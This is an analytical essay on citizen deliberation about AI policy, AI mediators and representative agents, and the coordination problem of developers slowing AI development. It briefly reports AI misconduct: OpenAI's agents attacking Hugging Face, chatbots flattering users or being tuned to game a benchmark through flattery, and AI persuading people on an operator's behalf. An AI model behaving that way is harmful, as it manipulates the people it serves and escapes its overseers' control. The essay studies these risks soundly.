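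A month later, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents (systems that plan and act for a user) with 503 people in the United States and India. The companies involved were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them.

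These are sensible wishes, but few people would object to them. The announcement doesn't give the share of participants who held each view. It also doesn't settle who should pay when an agent makes a bad investment that its user approved without reading the details, a question on which a company and its customers are likely to disagree.

French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly the same month. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 survey responses. Of those who responded, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organizers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and political leaning.

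On the first day, members set rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI and talked with two national politicians. On the second, they questioned experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the third, they narrowed these to five issues. On the fourth, they drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they disagreed, while someone edited the text on a large screen. They finished with 20 proposals.

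In an exit survey that 39 members completed, satisfaction with the final report averaged 10.4 out of 11, and nobody rated it negatively. But the members managed to agree by leaving important details open. One proposal calls for legislation and an independent body to verify that AI meets criteria for ethical and good practice. Ruth, Leon and Dale could all vote for that, since it doesn't specify what the auditors would test or who would see the results. Another proposal, to tax companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, is more contentious, but it gives no rate and no way to prove that AI was the cause.

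Much of this agreement probably existed before the members met. In the survey, 70% of respondents already wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, and only 12% disagreed. The more distinctive proposals emerged because members could set their own agenda. They asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theater so that people would keep meeting in person, an idea that a pollster writing questions about AI would probably not have thought of.

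Both methods give an incomplete picture of where people disagree. In a deliberative poll, the organizers can write specific proposals and count how many people oppose them, but they also decide what gets discussed. In an assembly, the members decide what to discuss, but they have to produce a common text in a few days, and the quickest way is to leave out what they disagree about. The Swiss report doesn't give the vote counts on its proposals, so readers can't see how many members voted against them.

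### Who takes part and who frames the discussion

Critics object that people who volunteer for these events are unusual. Only 9% of the people YouGov interviewed for Meta's AI forum took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative", partly because their initial opinions mostly resembled those of the control group. But the organizers drew both groups from people who had said they were interested, so the similarity between them can't show that either group resembled the public. In Germany, the two groups' initial opinions differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals.

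The most likely difference between the participants and the general public is interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants said before the discussion that they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. When Pew asked American adults the following February, 23% had used ChatGPT. Pew asked about only one product, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

Organizers can correct for the differences they measure. In Switzerland, 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the survey, and the weighted lottery reduced that share to 38% in the final group. People on the political right were harder to recruit, making up 11% of respondents who gave a political position, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the final group. Willingness to spend four days talking about AI can't easily be corrected for, because all the participants share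 it.

The best reply to this objection is that a mini-public drawn by lottery from volunteers is still much closer to the public than the people who otherwise shape AI laws. Colorado's working group, for example, had 18 members, who were there because they spoke for organized interests. Studying volunteers can also show whether discussion changes minds, at least among people like them, so the objection weakens Goyal and colleagues' findings less than it weakens any claim about what "the public" wants.

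A second worry is that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne, organized the Swiss assembly and funded it together with a foundation. One of its professors introduced AI to the members on the first day and spoke again on the second. The members later proposed long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. That proposal may have been right, and 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But the members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that people who have been steered might not notice.

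Meta's forum offers some reassurance on this point. In all four countries, participants turned against using past conversations without the user's knowledge, although this would presumably be convenient for a company that personalizes its products. Competing experts and a vetted briefing may have protected participants from a sales pitch, but these safeguards offer less protection when the agenda leaves out the most important question.

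Participants in all four countries also became more likely to think that AI has a positive impact, by between 4 and 9 points, and the Swiss members' view of AI improved too. This may be because people like AI more once they understand it, or because organizers who work with AI describe it favorably. Researchers could test this by having a critic and a supporter of AI each write a briefing, then randomly assigning half of the groups to each version. If both halves reached similar conclusions, it would be hard to argue that the organizers had steered them.

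### Groups that already agree

Discussion can also make people more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), Sunstein argues that people who lean the same way tend to move further in that direction after talking to each other. They mostly hear arguments for their own side, and anyone who wants the group's approval has a reason to sound a little more committed than the last speaker. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty studies of deliberation and polarization, about half of which found an increase in polarization and half a decrease.

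Deliberative polls try to avoid this by mixing people at random and giving everyone both sides' arguments. The most impressive evidence that this can work is America in One Room, which Fishkin and colleagues held in Dallas in September 2019. It brought together 523 registered voters, who discussed 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in groups of about 13. On 26 of the proposals, many Democrats and many Republicans started at opposite ends of the rating scale. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer together on 20 of those 26. Republican opinion shifted by 40 percentage points on some of the toughest immigration proposals, and Democratic opinion shifted as far on some of the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

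Random mixing works less well when most of the country leans the same way, as it does on some questions about AI. Only 13% of voters opposed mandatory safety testing in the AI Policy Institute's survey. About a quarter of random groups of ten would have no opponent of testing (0.87^10), and many others would have only one. Nina could easily be the only opponent in her group. The briefing would still contain her side's arguments, but she might be the only person willing to defend them.

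The opinions expressed in a group do seem to influence its members. Goyal and colleagues used language models to score 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberation on American political and economic reforms as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). Where a group's average score was half a point higher, its members' support for the proposal rose by about 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. The pattern was somewhat weaker among people who had said nothing about that proposal, but it still appeared, so speakers voicing opinions they had already changed don't fully explain it.

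Support for a proposal was also more strongly linked to opinion change when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, whereas new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as people responding to well-justified arguments. But they scored only whether a statement included an example or anecdote, so a misleading story could score as well as a typical case. The event also had no control group, and something else, such as the briefing, could have influenced both what people said and what they came to think.

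### What remains after the weekend

The agreement reached in Dallas mostly didn't last. In a survey ten months later, the participants' policy views had moved a long way back towards where they started. Compared with the control group, the lasting effect on those views was close to zero.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to advise a government, it doesn't matter that participants later forget the arguments, because the advice reflects what they thought when the arguments were fresh. This is a good answer about the quality of the advice. But a legislature that followed it would have to defend the resulting law to millions of people who never heard the arguments, and eventually to participants who no longer found them convincing. After a weekend of discussion on whether Australia should become a republic, participants no longer preferred a directly elected president, but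 Australians who hadn't attended still did.

The participants' voting plans did differ from the controls' a year later. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls. This is surprising because votes usually change less easily than opinions on policy. Fishkin and colleagues checked whether more Trump supporters had dropped out of one group than the other, and found that the groups' relative makeup had stayed about the same. The difference came mainly from people whose policy views were slightly left of center.

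Their explanation is that the weekend made people more engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more confident that their political opinions were worth hearing, and were more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. Someone with slightly left-leaning views who starts paying attention might then vote more consistently with those views. A gap of 24 points is large for one weekend, and it would be more credible if a second experiment replicated it. If the explanation is right, a deliberation on AI might have little lasting effect on what Dale thinks of audits but could make him more likely to notice how his senator votes on them.

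The benefits of deliberation go mainly to those who attend, so some researchers want far more people to attend. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated deliberation could extend those benefits beyond small random samples.

### Whether anyone acts on the results

Governments and companies are usually free to ignore a mini-public. The Swiss report calls its proposals a "working basis" for further discussion. In Stanford's announcement of the forum on AI agents, executives from Cohere and Meta praise the forum, but no company promises to change a product. Stanford's participants discussed Colorado's law in the same month that the governor convened the working group that rewrote it, but they had no seat in that group.

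There are good reasons not to make the results binding. Nobody elected the 40 Swiss members, and voters who disagreed with them could not remove them. If their decisions were law, companies would also have a strong incentive to lobby the members or compete to write the briefing.

Ireland avoided this problem by holding a referendum. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 people chosen to reflect the population recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee then studied the question, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved the change. The assembly's advice didn't have to be binding, and people who distrusted the assembly could vote against it. Places that hold referendums could do the same with an AI law, but voters would need a specific proposal to approve or reject, and most of the Swiss assembly's 20 proposals aren't specific enough to put on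 a ballot.

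## AI systems as mediators and representatives in public decisions

The Swiss assembly had only 40 members and needed four days to produce 20 proposals. No country could run enough assemblies for its whole population, so some researchers want AI to do part of the work. Some of their systems look for statements that opposing groups both accept. Others write a group's position from what its members say, or use an AI agent to argue on each person's behalf.

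### Finding and drafting shared statements

Polis is an open-source tool for finding statements that opposed groups accept. People post short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups those who vote alike and shows users where the groups agree and disagree. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users belong to one group and 200 to another. A statement that 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one accept has 74% support overall, while a statement that 70% of each group accepts has 70%. A simple vote count would rank the second statement lower, but a map of the groups would show that it has majority support in both.

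Governments already use AI tools in public deliberation. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) cites vTaiwan, a Taiwanese program that uses Polis to inform government decisions. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long written responses about a land-use dispute.

Polis users can only vote on statements that somebody has thought of. The Habermas Machine, an AI system, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe how they trained it, mostly at Google DeepMind, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

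The machine worked with groups of about five people. Each member spent five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system counted these predicted rankings as ballots, using a voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticized the winner. The machine then wrote revised statements for them to rank.

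Across 75 groups, members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and a bonus for winning, but professionals might have done better.

Members' opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues subtracted the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five five-person groups. It didn't rise when people only read each other's opinions. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general and not from AI.

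The machine was built to produce statements that people would approve of, but those statements still reflected minority opinions. On average, 29% of members were in the minority, and a computer analysis of the text found that the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. After members criticized the statements, the revised versions gave those opinions a weight of 36%.

The machine doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it doesn't inform participants either. If a group already holds a false belief about AI, the machine could produce a well-written statement of that belief. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, but it left out the usual expert testimony.

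A more basic objection is that people can accept a statement without resolving their disagreements. If Ruth, Leon and Dale discussed audits, the machine might write that independent auditors should examine powerful AI systems for serious harms and publish as much as is safe. All three could approve while still disagreeing about time and secrecy. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the "common ground" that the machine looks for in similarly modest terms, as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them.

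A mediator could instead write down what the group agrees on and what it still disputes. That would be close to a meta-agreement, and a legislator could learn more from it. Tessler and colleagues note that their machine's statements can already reflect a range of opinions. But they trained it to maximize approval, and people may prefer a statement that leaves out the disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from a critic named Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus can conflict with people's autonomy in a discussion. Volpe adds that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

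### Agents that speak for individuals

Polis and the Habermas Machine still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the limit on such systems, because AI speeds up the mediator but not the participants. An agent that spoke for its user could take part in many discussions while the user did other things.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Google DeepMind, built and tested such agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each agent interviews a person about an AI policy and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. A separate AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

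At first, agents representing invented people drafted open-ended policies for AI swarms (large numbers of agents working together) in 1,000 simulated discussions. They proposed sensible measures, such as human approval for high-stakes actions. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the invented people were satisfied with almost any general wording.

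Anthis and colleagues therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, these were requiring consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and letting people own their data. Any extra money for one priority had to come from the others, so vague wording could no longer satisfy everyone.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting such a budget, in random order:

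- Direct discussion: the participant argued for herself in a group with four AI agents that played other people.
- Representation: an agent interviewed her and took her place in the group.
- Single AI: she gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the budget without any discussion.

Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with representation at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from only one of their three satisfaction measures. The table shows the same calculation for the other two and gives the gaps in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings varied.

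| Measure | Direct discussion's lead over the single AI | Representation's lead over the single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

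On every measure, people rated being represented higher than giving input to a single AI. They rated speaking for themselves highest, although on fairness the difference from being represented was small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether an agent is a good substitute for talking to other people, because participants talked with AI agents even in the direct discussion. When asked to compare representation with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried, they split evenly. They also judged how the process felt, not whether the budget was good. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one wrote that it "was steamrolled".

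Anthis and colleagues ran another 5,947 simulated discussions to find out what makes an agent influential. They measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched what the person the agent represented wanted. If Ruth wants 70% of the money spent on preventing catastrophes and 10% on each of three other priorities, but the group settles on 40% for catastrophes and 20% for each of the others, the match is 70 out of 100, because 30% of the money has gone where she didn't want it.

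Agents achieved a closer match when instructed to write longer messages or to cooperate less. Asking for specific percentages also helped, and honest requests worked better than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later did better, as did those that ran on Claude Opus 5. Agents that ran on Mistral Large did worse than the rest.

These results raise a concern about political equality. Ruth could gain influence by telling her agent to be stubborn, but she has no similar way to make her vote count for more. If everyone did the same, the advantages might cancel out, but until then they would go to people who knew to do this or could pay for a better model. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested it.

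The Policy Writer, which in this study was one of Google's own Gemini models, also has influence. As with the tax on AI companies, for any proposed division, a majority may prefer a different one, so whoever writes the final draft can defend many different choices.

Agents could also discuss evidence that companies and governments won't share with the public. An agent could read the passages that Anthropic redacted from METR's report and take them into account when arguing for Dale. But Dale couldn't check whether the agent had drawn the right conclusion from evidence he wasn't allowed to see. He would have to trust whoever ran the agent, in addition to Anthropic, which he already has to trust about the redactions.

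### Simulated citizens

Skipping the interviews and simulating a public from survey data would be cheaper still. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, using a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors as the comparison. They created 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Six language models each played all 498 agents, who read short summaries of both sides' arguments and discussed them in groups of six for three rounds.

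Among real participants who took a side, 57.0% initially favored resuming construction. Support rose to 59.3% after they had studied the issue and was 59.2% after a three-day session. In the six simulated publics, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, and final support ranged from 31% to 49%. All six ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favored resuming it.

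The agents' discussions also seem to have had little effect. Agents that never saw anyone else's arguments ended within nine percentage points of those that did. When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly what the real panel had recommended, all their answers were correct, so a lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain the failure.

The real event had moderators and expert presentations, and the agents knew only five facts about each person, so a richer simulation might do better. But the problem also appeared in Flechtner's review of 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. These discussions were about as respectful and well argued as people's, but the agents began with only about a third as much diversity of opinion. Their views then spread further apart, whereas people's views usually move closer together.

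The agents that Anthis and colleagues tested had a better basis for representing people, because each had interviewed the person it represented. But the other four members of each group were invented, so participants were bargaining with a simulated public, which may have been easier to agree with than a real one. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to collect arguments that people can then consider for themselves.

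### Preparing people to talk to each other

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, including the use of live facial recognition by police. In about a third of the groups, members first spent seven minutes with a chatbot. It asked what they believed, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason, but didn't supply arguments. In another third, members answered similar questions in writing on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video.

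About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group on a standard index of discussion quality, which measures how well people justify their views and how respectfully they treat others. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed at the start.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have steered anyone. During the reflection, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of video watchers. But the video watchers caught up during the discussion, and by the end opinions had moved about equally far in both conditions. Discussion brought the most extreme members of each group closer together in every version of the experiment. The gap between them shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot and by 0.37 after the video.

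The same language model powered the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have scored participants too generously if they had picked up some of the chatbot's phrasing. Li and colleagues compared its scores with a second model's and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, which makes this less likely. But Flechtner warns that such scores measure how people talk and can miss whether they reason together. Even so, this use of AI requires less trust than using it as a mediator or agent, because people still argue and decide for themselves.

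### Interested companies and persuasive machines

Google DeepMind worked on the Habermas Machine, the agents and the reflection chatbot. Its parent company would have to follow many of the rules that such systems might help the public write. In 2023, OpenAI also paid ten teams to design ways for the public to participate in AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews that program and encourages alternatives from outside the technology industry.

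This doesn't mean that Google has slanted any results. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that bias in their machine's statements explained which way opinions moved, and found none. But they tested the machine on British issues such as asylum and childcare, in which Google has less of a stake than in AI regulation.

Weinberg argues that a government that bought such a system would struggle to check it, because most public bodies lack the staff to evaluate what vendors sell them. Weinberg also argues that automated summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. In one hypothetical example, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on an immigrant neighborhood. A summary that described the typical comment accurately might still fold their concern into "community impact" or leave it out, even though they have the most to lose.

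An AI system could also change people's minds on its operator's behalf. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about British policies. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's support for a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about an unrelated topic. AI moved it 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

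AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. In the budget simulations, wordier agents also gained influence, but over other AI systems, not people.

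Limits on length and speed could therefore make both mediators and agents safer, and an inspector could easily check whether a system obeyed them. But a system that did could still argue as well as a coached debater in millions of conversations at once.

### Judging whether AI's influence is acceptable

A chatbot's influence isn't always bad, since it may change someone's mind by explaining a policy accurately. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a test of this influence that doesn't require anyone to decide which way opinions ought to move. They compare it with the influence of a deliberative poll, which they regard as a fair way to change minds. If both move opinions in the same direction, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is benign.

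Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 proposals from earlier American deliberative polls, including America in One Room and the American part of Meta's forum. A control group talked about travel. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after people discussed them with a chatbot. The control group showed no such pattern, and the six chatbots had similar effects.

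However, the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale, and the chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots tell users what they want to hear, which a political opponent is less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation. If everyone in a country consulted a chatbot privately, the country might become better informed without becoming less divided.

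The benchmark also has the weaknesses of the polls behind it. About half of the proposals come from Meta's forum, where the effects of discussion on American participants were hard to tell from chance. Such noise usually hides a pattern rather than creating one, so the overall result is probably sound, but the polls are a poor guide to any single proposal. The oldest poll dates from 2019, and if the facts have changed since, a chatbot could be right to move people the other way.

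Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train their models to match the polls, and they point out that a model could produce the same changes in opinion in very different ways. A company that optimized for the benchmark might teach its chatbot to reach the approved result through flattery.

The 65 proposals cover chatbot design, voting, climate, taxes and benefits, but not whether to license or audit AI developers. A developer's chatbot would be most likely to favor its maker on those two questions. To test for this bias, researchers would first need a deliberative poll on licensing and audits, preferably one that no AI company had organized.

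## Why shared aims can fail to produce joint action

Suppose a poll found that nearly everyone, including the people who run AI companies, wanted AI development to slow down. It might still not slow down. Each company could want the whole industry to slow down but keep racing because it expected its competitors to do the same. This would be a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties like less than one they could have reached by acting together.

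In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The situation might be a prisoner's dilemma, as that title suggests, or an assurance game, which is easier to escape.

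### Two games

Two developers must each choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means improving their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Each number is the value a developer places on an outcome, counting both profits and risks.

| This developer's choice | If the other paces | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

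In both games, the developers would rather both pace (4 each) than both race (2 each), and each does worst if it paces alone. The games differ only in what a developer gets by racing while the other paces. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 5, more than the 4 it would get by pacing. Racing is therefore better whatever the other does, so two sensible developers both race and get 2 each. In the assurance game it gets only 3, so a developer that is sure its rival will pace wants to pace too.

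But a developer may not be sure that the other will pace. If the other developer paces with probability p, pacing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is therefore worthwhile only if the other developer is at least 50% likely to pace. If each puts the chance at 40%, pacing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so both race although both would prefer that neither did. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing is worth 1 + 3p and racing 2 + 3p, so racing is one point better however much the developers trust each other.

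Trust has to be much higher when there are more developers. Suppose there are six, and a single racer is enough to spoil the benefits of pacing. If each of the other five is 85% likely to pace, independently, the chance that all five do is 0.85^5, or about 44%, so racing is still the better choice. Each would have to be at least 87% likely to pace for pacing to be the better choice. This estimate is too pessimistic if the racer is far behind, since the others could ignore it for a while.

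### Penalties, verification and promises

A penalty of more than one point for racing ends the prisoner's dilemma. With a two-point penalty, a racer gets 3 against a pacer and 0 against another racer, and pacing scores higher in both cases. Even a half-point penalty helps in the assurance game, where pacing becomes the better choice once the other player is more than 25% likely to pace, rather than more than 50%. But a penalty only works if racers are caught. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, a two-point penalty averages one point, which would barely cancel the advantage of racing in the prisoner's dilemma.

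Verification lets each developer see what the other is doing. In an assurance game, that can be enough to get both to slow down. If one developer slows down and lets its rival confirm it, the rival does best by slowing down too, because its payoff is then 4 rather than the 3 it would get by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would confirm that the first developer had slowed down and then race, for a payoff of 5.

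Verification can still help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer paces until it sees the other race, and then races in every later round. A developer that races first gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of the 4 per round it would get if both kept pacing. Pacing is therefore better if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If racing goes unnoticed for two rounds, that chance has to be at least 58%. Ruth would point out that a developer that expects to win outright with its next model has no later rounds to consider.

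A promise doesn't change a prisoner's dilemma unless breaking it lowers the developer's payoff by more than a point, perhaps through lost customers or staff. It should help more in an assurance game, where a developer that expects others to believe its promise does best by keeping it. However, Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a developer planning to race would make the same promise, because it gets 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if its rival races. Experiments are more encouraging. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues found that players in a similar game reliably reached the better outcome when both could send a message first, but less reliably when only one could. The players were risking small sums, though, while a developer could be risking the future of the company.

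### Which game AI resembles

Axios describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. This description fits both games. To tell which one applies, we would need to know what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals would slow down.

AI companies may face a prisoner's dilemma, because one that kept going while its rivals waited might take much of a very large business. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. The company also wouldn't bear all the losses from a disaster, since its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while the rest of the world could lose far more.

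The argument for an assurance game is that a disaster would harm the winner too. Suppose racing alone would be worth 5 if it were safe, but a chief executive thinks it carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would reduce her payoff by 20. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average, and if the other payoffs stay the same, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. With these numbers, any chance of disaster above 5% has the same effect.

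People's beliefs about the danger therefore help determine which game they are in. Ruth would be in an assurance game, and Nina might be in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who sees almost no danger could even prefer that everyone race. That seems close to President Trump's view. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump and Ruth want different things, so they don't have a coordination problem.

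Companies have sometimes slowed down alone, which seems inconsistent with a pure prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and the company later canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But both decisions followed problems with OpenAI's own systems that could have brought lawsuits or lost it customers, so they don't show that OpenAI would pass up a chance to overtake a more cautious rival. An assurance game seems plausible for executives who take the danger seriously, but it remains unproven because nobody has yet faced that choice.

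### Knowing what others think

Two developers can both prefer to pace development and still fail to do so because of what they believe about each other. Suppose OpenAI learns in confidence that Anthropic would pace if OpenAI did, but Anthropic doesn't know that OpenAI has learned this. Anthropic may race because it expects OpenAI to race, and OpenAI may race because it expects Anthropic to reason this way. They lack common knowledge, which Aumann's theorem about disagreement also required. To have it, each must know the other's view, know that the other knows this, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help create common knowledge because people in a crowd can see that everyone else is watching.

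People can also misjudge what others think. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold an opinion but believe that most others don't. Researchers don't seem to have measured how far the public misjudges support for AI rules, so studies of climate policy serve here as an analogy. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022). Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but people guessed on average that only 37% to 43% did. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap across 125 countries. 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but respondents guessed that only 43% of others in their country would.

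Errors of that size could prevent joint action in an assurance game with a 50% threshold. Real support is above the threshold but perceived support is below it, so everyone would wait for a majority that already exists. Politicians' offices can make the same mistake. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) that senior staff often misjudged what their constituents wanted, and that those with more contact with business groups tended to do worse.

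The gap between actual and perceived support may be smaller for AI regulation than for climate policy. Climate policy has divided the American parties for decades, so people may picture its opponents more easily, and pollsters spent much of 2026 publicizing the majority support for AI regulation.

### Pledges, letters and essays

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The original pledge bound only Anthropic, which could change it without asking anyone. Outsiders could read the company's risk reports but could not make it stop training.

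The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to race, since pacing alone is the worst outcome in both games. But the new rule doesn't help the industry coordinate. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted the rule, at most one would pause. A promise to pause if the others did would be more useful.

Anthropic moved towards that idea in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Its two decisions are consistent, and suggest that it would rather slow down with others than race, but would race if the alternative were slowing down alone. They don't show whether it would race if its rivals slowed down first.

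The July letter, which 1,224 employees signed, asked for less than its title suggests. It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The letter bound nobody, because the signatories don't run the companies, and outsiders could check little except who had signed.

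It probably did more to create common knowledge. A researcher who privately worried about the race could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors were worried too, and that her managers could also see this. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down.

In September the chief executive of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could report incidents and check whether it follows its own safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on unchecked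 progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic agreed to let the evaluators inspect it without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI, its main rival, would do the same. This is how an assurance game should go. But the evaluators would mostly check safety practices, which a company can follow while racing, and neither company promised to slow down by any particular amount. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, AI would appear to advance more slowly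 while the companies kept racing.

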